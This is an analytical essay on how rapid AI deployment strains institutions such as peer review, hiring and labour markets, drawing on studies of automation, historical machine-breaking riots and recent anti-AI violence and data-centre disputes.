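The video comes closest to restoring the lost effort, because a person who does not understand a proof will struggle to explain it for 20 minutes. Watching all 1,665 videos would take nearly 700 hours, but reviewers need to watch one only when they suspect something. AI may soon be able to coach an author through a convincing explanation, or fake one. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the rules have protected the quality of its reviews.

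The website arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, relies on punishment instead. It will ban researchers for a year if moderators find clear evidence of unchecked AI text in their papers, such as a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes (Maruccia, 2026, *ArXiv will ban researchers for a year if they submit papers with AI slop*). Researchers can appeal. The rule will catch careless people but miss anyone who deletes such traces before submitting.

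Reviewers use AI as well. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, estimated that 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated. Pangram has a commercial interest in high estimates, but even if the true share were half that, many authors would have received an AI-generated review instead of an expert's.

### Hiring

LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 job applications a minute in mid-2025, 45 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the New York Times. One-click applications and a weak job market probably contributed, so the increase is weak evidence of AI's effect.

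The economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied how AI writing tools affected hiring on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Before the tools arrived, employers preferred applicants who had tailored their proposals to the job, and those applicants were more likely to do the work well. Afterwards, a tailored proposal no longer predicted good work. Galdin and Silbert estimate that without this signal, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These percentages come from a model of the market, but they observed the signal weakening in the data.

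Universities face the same problem when they hire researchers. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026), a computer scientist and former department chair, writes that AI inflates the number of papers and hides who did the work. Disclosures will not help for long, because authors will word them carefully once their careers depend on them. Recommendation letters, the traditional remedy, now often seem to be written by AI too. A group of theory faculty has proposed that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and question candidates closely about them. This moves effort from writing to explaining, as STOC's video does, but takes more of the department's time.

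AI may be able to do some of the questioning. In a 2025 field experiment, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, mostly in the Philippines, to an interview with a person or with an AI voice system. Human recruiters made the final decision in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer and 17 per cent more likely to still be in the job a month later. An interview is harder to fake than a letter, and the AI made it cheap enough to offer to everyone. Choosing a professor is a much less standard task, and Fortnow suspects departments would be uneasy about leaving it to software.

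### Where AI has helped

Some academic conferences have used AI to improve the papers and reviews they receive. Before its 2026 deadline, STOC offered authors feedback on their drafts from a tool based on Google's Gemini model. STOC's *Experimental Program* describes the tool as a way to find technical mistakes before submission. Google reported that 97 per cent of authors who answered a survey found it helpful, though authors who disliked the idea could opt out. ICLR ran a more rigorous test in 2025 on about 20,000 reviews. An AI system sent suggestions to randomly chosen reviewers, and 27 per cent of those who received them revised their reviews. Evaluators who did not know which version was which usually preferred the revised one.

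AI can take over more of the checking when a computer can verify the answer. Some of the proofs that OpenAI released in October came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so reviewers don't have to check that those proofs are correct, though someone still has to decide whether the results matter. No comparable check exists for a cover letter or a witness statement.

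In a 2025 trial, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned 127 American law students to do legal tasks with and without AI. Two AI tools raised productivity by 34 to 140 per cent on most tasks. One, a general reasoning model, introduced some fabrications. The other was built for lawyers and searched real legal sources, and students who used it produced about as many fabrications as students without AI. This is good evidence for building tools for particular institutions, although the trial did not test how years of such help affect students' skills.

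Results in education and government are more uneven. In a 2024 Stanford University trial, about half of 900 tutors got an AI assistant that suggested what to say next. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. The British government gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant in late 2024, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

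Better advice also does nothing if people ignore it. Using records from New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues calculated in 2018 that an algorithm deciding which defendants to release before trial could cut crime by released defendants by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring its judges to consider a simpler risk score. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges released slightly more defendants at first, then gradually returned to their old habits.

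## Does replacing workers quickly lead to unrest?

Mass layoffs would strain a society's ability to settle conflict more than a flood of AI-written briefs does. Some economists argue that competition will push firms to replace workers with AI faster than is good even for the firms, and riots have sometimes followed when machines took people's work. But competition would lead to riots only if firms actually cut jobs, the people affected couldn't find comparable income, and enough of them turned to violence instead of moving away or voting for someone else.

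### The layoff trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) build a model based on the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker then has less to spend, so every firm in the industry loses some sales.

Suppose ten firms share a market equally. One of them automates a job and saves 10, and the worker's lost spending costs the industry 30. The firm bears a tenth of that loss, or 3, so it gains 7, while the industry as a whole loses 20. If all ten firms automate one such job, each saves 10 but loses 30 in sales, leaving it 20 worse off. A firm that held back alone would save nothing and lose 27 in sales to its rivals' layoffs, so it would do even worse.

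These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by automating whatever the others do. The dilemma is harsher than in some models of races between AI developers, where a firm may slow down if its rival does. More competition makes the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear all 30 and keep the worker, while one of a hundred firms would bear only 0.3.

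Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on each automated job fully corrects this. The right rate is the loss that a firm imposes on its rivals, which is 27 in the example. Automating would then leave the firm 20 worse off, which equals the industry's loss. A tax on profits doesn't work, because a 20 per cent tax would cut the firm's gain from 7 to 5.6, and the firm would still automate. A universal basic income, paid equally to everyone, makes people better off but adds the same amount to sales whether or not a firm automates, so it doesn't change the incentive to automate. Retraining and profit-sharing help only in part, since they return only some of the lost spending. A tax in one country could push the work abroad. The tax also has to be higher if AI lets a firm produce more as well as save money.

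The figures of 10 and 30 exaggerate the danger. Losing 30 in sales to save 10 would require, for example, a worker paid 30 who spent all of it on this industry's products, was replaced by AI costing 20, and found no other income. In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost pay. The sales loss is then half the saving, so firms as a group gain from some automation, though they still do too much of it.

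The table applies the paper's formulas to ten firms with those costs, varying only how much pay displaced workers recover. Each job is harder to automate than the last, until converting the final one costs as much as a worker's wage.

| Lost pay that displaced workers recover | Jobs that competing firms automate | Jobs that would maximise the firms' joint profits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 20% |
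| 30% | 67% | 35% |
| 70% | 69% | 55% |
| All of it | 70% | 70% |
| 120%, because they find better jobs | 71% | 80% |

The trap therefore exists only if displaced workers end up poorer. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think they usually do, and evidence from past layoffs supports this view. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that experienced workers who lost their jobs at struggling Pennsylvania firms in the 1980s were, years later, still earning about a quarter less than they otherwise would have.

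Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model one industry in one period, which they consider cautious because layoffs in one industry also hurt sales in others. But some of what they leave out would reduce the danger. Lower prices leave customers more to spend elsewhere, and a central bank can cut interest rates when spending falls. In December 2026 the US Federal Reserve faced the opposite problem, as inflation was above its target and economists expected it to raise rates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way. They suggest watching for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, most likely in industries with many small competitors.

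### Have employers cut jobs?

American unemployment figures show no mass displacement. The Standard's *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026) reports that the rate was 4.0 per cent in November, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, and that new claims for unemployment benefits had just fallen to their lowest in 57 and a half years. But employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and 178,000 people left the labour force, which lowers the unemployment rate without anybody finding work. Retirements and tighter immigration rules also mean that the economy needs few new jobs to keep the rate steady.

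Young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI have fared much worse than workers overall. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers. Total employment in this sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. The exposed group is therefore 19 per cent smaller than if it had grown as fast as the rest. This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

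Employers have mostly produced this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) finds that unemployment has also risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially for the young, because unemployed people take longer to find work.

It is less clear whether AI caused this gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Employment is flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help them work. But the gap shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They present their results as descriptive, not as an estimate of AI's effect.

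Danish evidence suggests that something other than AI has reduced young people's employment in occupations exposed to it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not account for the fall. Earnings and hours also changed no differently for chatbot users than for other workers, and the data are precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2 per cent. However, the records stop in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Comparing workplaces by whether they encouraged chatbot use would also miss employers that had not yet adopted AI but had stopped hiring juniors because they expected to adopt it.

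Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. This held even when they counted those who wanted a job but were not looking for one. The finding conflicts with the payroll evidence less than it seems to, since a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed.

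According to SunStar's *IMF*, International Monetary Fund researchers examined more than 700 million online job advertisements in 110 economies. They found that demand for workers in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by almost 10 per cent relative to other occupations, then largely stopped falling even as AI continued to improve. There was no significant effect in the poorest countries.

### What happens to people who lose their jobs

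Goldman Sachs studied more than 15,000 Americans who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* reports that since 2025, workers whom AI had probably displaced have taken about a month longer to find a job than other laid-off workers. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later. The bank inferred who had lost a job to AI from the worker's occupation and industry and from whether the employer had abolished the position, so some of these people lost their jobs for other reasons. Its economists consider the effects similar in size to those of earlier waves of technology. Effects of this size are bad for the workers concerned, but societies have coped with larger ones before.

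Call centres are probably the best place to watch, because AI can already do much of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide employment in October 2026 was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, after eight consecutive quarters of year-on-year decline. In middle-income countries, only 10.8 per cent of call-centre workers who change jobs move into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. In terms of the layoff trap, most of these workers recover much but not all of their income.

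Some call-centre work may move to cheaper countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when AI can translate, much as automatic translation once increased exports on eBay. The fall of 5.3 per cent also took nearly three years. At that pace, call-centre jobs would take decades to disappear, though the most recent quarter had the steepest drop so far.

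### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

Economists have turned to history to study how people react to losing work on a much larger scale than present-day figures cover. Between 1830 and 1832, English farm workers and village craftsmen burned barns and haystacks, attacked officials and broke threshing machines in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. They sent farmers threatening letters signed by an invented leader, Captain Swing. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine could do it with about a fifth of the labour.

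Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, measured how much threshing machines contributed to riots across 9,674 parishes. They identified machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from farming surveys, and riots from court records and news reports. The chance of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a threshing machine and 13.6 per cent in those without.

That difference could overstate or understate the machines' effect on unrest. Farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, and parishes with machines may have been unusual in other ways. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with clay soil had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. Parishes with lighter soil had more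 machines and, in 1830, more riots. Before 1830, they had no more unrest than other parishes and spent no more on poor relief.

By the soil method, each additional machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, while a simple comparison of parishes gives only 0.35 to 0.39. Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the gap to missing records of machines, which make the simple comparison understate the effect. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of them. The soil method would overstate the effect if wheat parishes differed in some other way that began to matter only in 1830, such as how farmers hired and paid their men. The evidence that machines caused riots is strong, but the number of riots per machine is much less certain.

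The link between machines and riots was much weaker where labourers could find other work. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, it was only a third as strong as in the other half, presumably because labourers could leave for the town. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to graze a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth could not use the soil method for these comparisons, and they regard the results as suggestive.

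Andrew Meikle built the first threshing machine in 1786, but farmers adopted it in large numbers only after 1810. The riots began in August 1830, 44 years after the invention, following a poor harvest and news of revolution in France. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the unrest to a wildfire. He said somebody will always throw a match, so the question is why the forest was dry, meaning which underlying conditions let a trigger set off riots.

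The army put the riots down, and a special commission sentenced 252 people to death, although the government hanged only 19. An earlier working paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that new technology and patents spread more slowly for decades in the areas that had rioted, but Caprettini and Voth's published conclusions do not include this finding. The riots also helped bring about the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote. Disorder can therefore lead to stronger institutions, though few of the labourers who rioted gained the vote.

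The Luddites, textile workers who broke machinery mainly between 1811 and 1813, are better known but harder to interpret. In Nottinghamshire they smashed knitting frames, a type of machine that was two centuries old, complaining that employers used them to make shoddy stockings and hired untrained workers at low pay. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked machines that did replace them. Napoleon's blockade had also ruined trade, and bread was expensive. Nobody has separated the effect of the machines from that of war and hunger as carefully as Caprettini and Voth did for threshing machines. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties.

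### Robots and votes

Workers in modern democracies have usually expressed this kind of grievance by voting. In a 2021 paper, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, when factories were installing industrial robots. They used age, education and similar traits to estimate which job each person would probably have held before the robots came, because a welder who lost his job to a robot may now drive a taxi. They then measured each person's exposure by combining that estimate with how easily a machine could do the job and how fast the country was adopting robots. More exposed people were more likely to vote for the radical right, and the result held after adjusting for attitudes to immigration and for globalisation.

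Frey, Berger and Chen found in a 2018 paper that Donald Trump gained more support in 2016 in areas of the United States that had installed more robots. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the election. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect from robots, or from almost anything else that moved a few votes, could have decided them.

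Voting for a radical party is a form of backlash rather than social breakdown, although a party that wins this way may later weaken courts or elections. The two studies also cover factory workers, whose towns often depended on one or two employers. Nobody yet knows whether a junior accountant who cannot find a first job would vote the same way, or vote at all.

### What softens the blow, and what makes it worse

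Large waves of automation have often passed without violence. Between 1920 and 1940 the American telephone company AT&T installed automatic exchanges that replaced most of the women who connected local calls, and no violence followed. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found that when a city switched, the number of young operators there fell by 50 to 80 per cent almost at once. Ten years later, women who had been operators at the time of the switch were more likely to be in worse-paid work or to have stopped working. But young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as before, because offices and restaurants were hiring.

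Germany adopted robots with similarly little disruption. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found that new jobs in services fully offset the factory jobs that robots replaced. Firms kept their existing staff and trained them for other tasks. Young people lost the most, because factories hired fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see a closely similar pattern in America now. Protecting people who already have jobs may be the most peaceful way to automate, but the losses then fall on those with the least experience and the fewest savings.

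Government spending cuts can lead to unrest. In *Austerity and Anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth (2020) counted riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 25 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Years with deep spending cuts had roughly twice as many incidents as years in which spending rose. Recessions did not explain the difference, and tax rises had little effect. Cuts caused less unrest in countries where parliaments and courts limited the government more tightly. The count combines peaceful demonstrations with killings. Governments also rarely make deep cuts in good times, so some of the link probably reflects existing problems that would have led to unrest anyway.

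AI deployment could easily coincide with austerity. Most rich countries raise a large share of their revenue from wages, through income tax and social insurance contributions. If AI moved income from wages to profits, revenue might fall just as more people claimed benefits, and a government already in debt might respond by cutting those benefits. The tax on automated jobs that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose would raise money during this shortfall, and they suggest spending it on retraining or wage insurance. A government that could borrow through the transition would not need the tax to raise this money.

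### Is AI different?

The most obvious difference is speed. Threshing machines took more than 40 years to go from invention to riots, while the gap in young people's employment opened in under four. But this gap has opened through jobs that employers never advertised, so there is no group of laid-off workers to gather in protest. A labourer in 1830 knew which farmer had bought the machine, but a graduate whose 200 applications go unanswered cannot tell whether AI, high interest rates or a weak CV is to blame, which makes it harder to organise a protest against anyone in particular.

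Farm labourers and welders did manual work, whereas AI has so far mostly affected office workers and people with degrees. These workers live mainly in cities, where other jobs are close by, and Caprettini and Voth's evidence suggests this should make unrest less likely. But educated people can turn to protest when their hopes are disappointed. Campante and Chor (2012) studied the background to the Arab Spring and found that people who earned less than their schooling would predict were more likely to join protests. The Arab countries also had authoritarian governments that left few other outlets for discontent.

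Women may bear more of the loss than men. Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) compares American employment in 2017–19 with 2023–26. For each extra point on a scale of AI exposure from 0 to 3.5, men's employment grew by 6.3 per cent and women's by 0.2 per cent. The researchers warn that other changes over the same period may also have affected these figures. The Swing crowds consisted entirely of farm workers and craftsmen, so the history of machine-breaking is a poor guide to how women in offices would respond.

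The hardest difference to judge is whether people can retrain for work that AI will not soon take over. Good training can raise earnings. Hyman (2018) studied American workers who applied for help after losing jobs to foreign trade, comparing those whose applications went to lenient officials with those whose applications went to strict ones. The workers who got retraining earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) found that programmes that worked with employers to train people for specific industries raised earnings by 14 to 39 per cent in the following year. These programmes are small and screen their applicants, so a national version might raise earnings less.

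Retraining also has to prepare workers for jobs that will last. Ten years ago many governments urged displaced workers to learn to code, and Pew Research Center now places software developers among the occupations most exposed to AI. But AI may also make it easier to change careers. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users were more likely than other workers to have switched occupation since 2022, often into IT support or clerical work that does not require formal qualifications. The switchers' earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. They were a small group and may have been unusually ambitious, but English threshers in 1830 had no similar way to change occupation without moving to an industrial city such as Manchester.

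## Is hostility to AI already turning into disorder?

Opponents of AI in rich democracies can vote, unlike most of the labourers who broke threshing machines in 1830. They can also sue and march, and nearly all of them have kept to these methods. Since late 2025, however, a small minority has attacked or threatened people who build AI or officials who approve data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on.

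### What people think of AI

An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought it was developing too fast, and 39 per cent of all adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

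Poll results depend a good deal on the question asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But in an October poll, only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Both figures can be right, because people may worry about a disaster they think unlikely. In the October poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society, yet half said it was good for them personally.

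The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, and has hardly moved since; it was 52 per cent in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). An increase in the number of worried people therefore cannot explain why Americans began to attack AI's leaders and supporters in 2026. Gallup (2026) did find that attitudes had recently cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

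In a 2026 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Most of the evidence about disorder comes from Europe and North America, so it may not apply elsewhere.

*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who they expect to gain and lose from AI, then used latent class analysis to group them by the pattern of their answers. A sizeable group saw AI as a threat that harms consumers and replaces workers' skills instead of adding to them. People with these beliefs tended to prefer policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt, and the beliefs already followed party lines. Politicians could therefore easily take up the issue, which would give the anger an outlet in elections but could also make AI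 another source of partisan distrust.

### The fight over data centres

Few people ever meet an AI developer, but a data centre is built on a specific site and needs a permit from the local council. Nearly three quarters of voters in the Quinnipiac poll would oppose a data centre in their community, including 85 per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

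Opponents mostly talk about electricity and water. The Soufan Center, a security research organisation, studied social media posts for *A Year of Monitoring* (2026). The study describes a family in Georgia that faces the forced sale of its home to make way for a power line that would send 70 to 80 per cent of its electricity to data centres.

These opponents often win. By July 2026, New York had imposed the first statewide moratorium in the US on the largest data centres, and voters in Monterey Park, California, had banned data centres permanently. On 3 November, by CNBC's count, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres and approved nearly all of them.

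Opponents have also stopped projects without a vote. In September 2025 Google withdrew a plan for a data centre in Indianapolis shortly before the city council was due to vote on it. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked by local opposition and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. These sums overstate how much construction is lost, because delayed projects may still go ahead and developers can apply elsewhere.

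### Attacks and threats

On 6 April 2026 somebody fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis city councillor's front door while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. The attacker left a note that read "No data centers". Five days earlier a city commission had approved a $500 million data centre in the councillor's district, a project he had publicly supported. Police had made no arrest by late October.

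On 10 April a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He then went to the company's headquarters and, according to prosecutors, threatened to burn the building and kill the people in it. Nobody died at either place. Investigators say he carried a text that described AI as a threat to humanity and listed AI leaders as targets. He has pleaded not guilty to federal and state charges, including two of attempted murder.

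*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counts both attacks as terrorism. But McCabe found no link between the attackers and no coordinated campaign, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). McCabe also found that white supremacists in Michigan and Texas had attached antisemitic messages to the campaign against data centres.

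Attacks in Europe have disrupted more people's lives. Sabotage of power cables in Berlin in January 2026 cut off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses, according to *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026). An anarchist network claimed responsibility and said it was acting against the fossil fuel industry and AI data centres. The network has existed since 2011 and has carried out at least 13 attacks, so AI may be a new justification for a campaign that was already under way.

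The link to AI is weaker still in some later American cases. In June the FBI announced that it had stopped a plot to attack a sporting event at the White House. According to an affidavit, one suspect had been in contact with a group whose complaints included data centres' use of water (Abrams 2026, *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*). By early September vandals had also destroyed more than 240 cameras that use AI to read number plates, but many people object to these cameras as surveillance and would probably do so even if they didn't use AI.

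Some protests have turned into break-ins. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in September protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres. In November, Amsterdam police arrested between 150 and 200 people at a site where a developer is building a data centre for Microsoft. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*, the organisers had planned a peaceful protest, but another group apparently joined it and broke through the fences. Amsterdam had already banned new data centres until at least 2030, but the ban did not stop this one.

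Lubrano points out that there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology violence, and that many of these attacks are classified in current databases under headings such as "anarchist" or "right-wing". Without a count from before 2022, researchers cannot tell how much of the apparent increase comes from more attacks and how much from more news coverage.

Threats are more common than attacks, but they are hard to count. The Soufan Center tracked posts about data centres on X and Reddit from July 2025 to July 2026. It found hundreds that contained threatening language, a small fraction of the hostile posts. Most of the direct threats were against buildings rather than people, and many other posts looked like angry exaggeration.

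Threats have nonetheless driven some people out of public life. The treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned, citing threats over a data centre under construction there. Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* also reports that officials in Tyrone Township, Michigan, received violent messages from all over the country, even though the township had no data centre in development and had a moratorium in force. A video had spread online of the officials declining to say whether they had signed secrecy agreements with a developer.

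American politicians were receiving more threats regardless of AI. The US Capitol Police investigated 14,938 threats and other worrying communications aimed at members of Congress, their families and their staff in 2025, up from 9,474 in 2024. AI may be a new subject of hostility within a general decline in how people treat officials.

### The accountability gap

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a Canadian terrorism scholar, described three kinds of grievance that might lead to violence over AI in an April 2026 article. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026) summarises his explanation. Economic grievances include lost jobs, concentrated wealth and the burdens on places that host data centres. Grievances about state and institutional power involve the belief that governments are failing to control AI or are using it to watch and harm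 people. Social and personal grievances involve isolation, loss of identity, and injuries that people blame on an AI system.

In Veilleux-Lepage's account, the accountability gap connects these domains. If an official refuses a woman's claim for benefits, she knows whom to blame, but if software refuses it under rules that designers wrote months earlier without knowing anything about her, no single person made the decision. He argues that people in her position may turn their anger on someone or something they can see, such as an executive, a councillor or a building. He also describes a "tempo problem", his version of the pacing problem, in which people who see institutions fall behind AI conclude that they have no lawful remedy, and some may look for an unlawful one.

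The April attacks only partly fit this explanation. The Indianapolis councillor had publicly backed a particular building, so the attacker could easily identify somebody responsible for it. The San Francisco suspect allegedly feared a future catastrophe, which is different from suffering a harm without knowing who caused it. Not knowing whom to blame might matter more for graduates who cannot find work and are unsure whether AI is the reason. If Veilleux-Lepage is right, that uncertainty could lead them to direct their anger at the nearest data centre.

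Veilleux-Lepage's article does not test a hypothesis against data or try to predict when or how often violence will occur. He acknowledges the objection that hundreds of millions of people share these anxieties, yet fewer than a handful have allegedly acted on them. He replies that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient. That is plausible, but so many people have the grievance that it does little to help police find the few who are dangerous.

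### Do people still believe that peaceful politics works?

One reassuring interpretation of events so far is that votes and moratoriums are defusing the anger at AI. According to Exame, McCabe notes that parties and civic groups have taken up people's concerns about AI, and that Cold War protests against nuclear technology were mostly peaceful. Abrams thinks that moratoriums on data centres, which 14 states were considering in June, could relieve some of the pressure behind the violence.

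Other evidence suggests that people turn to violence when they decide that lawful means don't work. McCabe cites the African National Congress, which formed an armed wing in 1961 after the police put down the Sharpeville protest and the government banned the organisation. AI's opponents have faced nothing comparable. Abrams relies on milder signs that people feel shut out. In 2025 only 17 per cent of Americans trusted their government to do what is right most of the time, and some of the largest technology companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying over nine months before the 2026 elections.

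If feeling shut out leads to violence, attacks and threats should be rarer where opponents have recently won. The few known cases are mixed evidence. The Indianapolis shooting came days after opponents of a data centre lost, but Google had withdrawn plans for another in the same city the previous September. Tyrone Township had already halted data centres but still received threats, mostly because outsiders did not know about the halt. Researchers could test the idea better by comparing threats after the 3 November votes in places that voted with those in similar places that did not.

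Peaceful politics also offers more to some opponents of AI than to others. A town can refuse a data centre, but it cannot vote on whether a company trains a more powerful model or whether firms elsewhere stop hiring graduates. Only national governments could do much about those decisions, and the bills on frontier AI before Congress had not become law. The reassuring interpretation is therefore fairly convincing about people who object to noise and electricity bills, but much less so about people who believe AI may soon kill everyone, because nothing they have won locally reduces that danger.

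### Harm from the backlash and from the response

Some people worry less about violence than about lawful opponents, who might stop data centres from being built. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for digital policy, said in November that the EU needed more data centres to develop AI but should build them with care, according to CNews' *Арестованы почти 200 человек, в знак протеста прорвавшихся на площадку ЦОДа Microsoft* (2026). American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends a federal framework that would make data centres easier to build and better protected against attack.

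Germany's move away from nuclear power shows how much a peaceful backlash can cost. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, public pressure led the government to close roughly half of Germany's nuclear capacity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that this cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution, because power companies burned more coal.

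A data centre is easier to relocate than a nuclear plant, so a company that fails in one town can build in another. Refusing may be sensible for a town, because it would put up with the noise and the strain on its grid while AI users everywhere shared the benefit. But if every town refuses, nobody gets the benefit. A bill before Congress would require states' electricity utilities to consider making data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Such payments would give towns less reason to object.

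The authorities can also do harm if they treat critics as a threat. Veilleux-Lepage and Lubrano both warn against this, partly because most of the critics' concerns are legitimate and partly because surveillance would support extremists' claim that peaceful opposition is useless. In July 2026 an intelligence centre in Orange County, California, issued a bulletin telling police to watch council meetings about number-plate cameras for suspicious behaviour. Cybernews' *Police warned to watch people opposing Flock cameras at public meetings* reports that the bulletin listed large crowds and emotional confrontations among the risks, but also stated that officials knew of no specific and credible threat.

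Federal agencies have also begun to circulate reports on "anti-technology extremists". Hedges, in *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of ‘Terrorism’*, interviews the journalist Daniel Boguslaw, who read more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the FBI and other agencies for WIRED and found that their lists of suspicious activities included things peaceful protesters could easily do. According to SOFX, a news site about special operations forces, the FBI told WIRED that it investigates people who commit or intend violence, crimes or threats to national security. The agencies have real attacks to prevent, but lists that also fit peaceful protesters make the few dangerous people harder to find.

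## Could these pressures reinforce one another and do lasting damage?

Other parts of society can remedy most of the harms that critics attribute to rapid deployment. Universities can supervise exams when more students cheat, and legislatures can set rules when companies cut corners. The more serious fear is that AI could weaken these remedies while it causes the harms. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) describes how technology can cause turbulence between countries, firms and social groups. They may then break old bargains, try to gain an advantage and stop trusting each other, which would make it harder for them to act together against shared dangers, including war.

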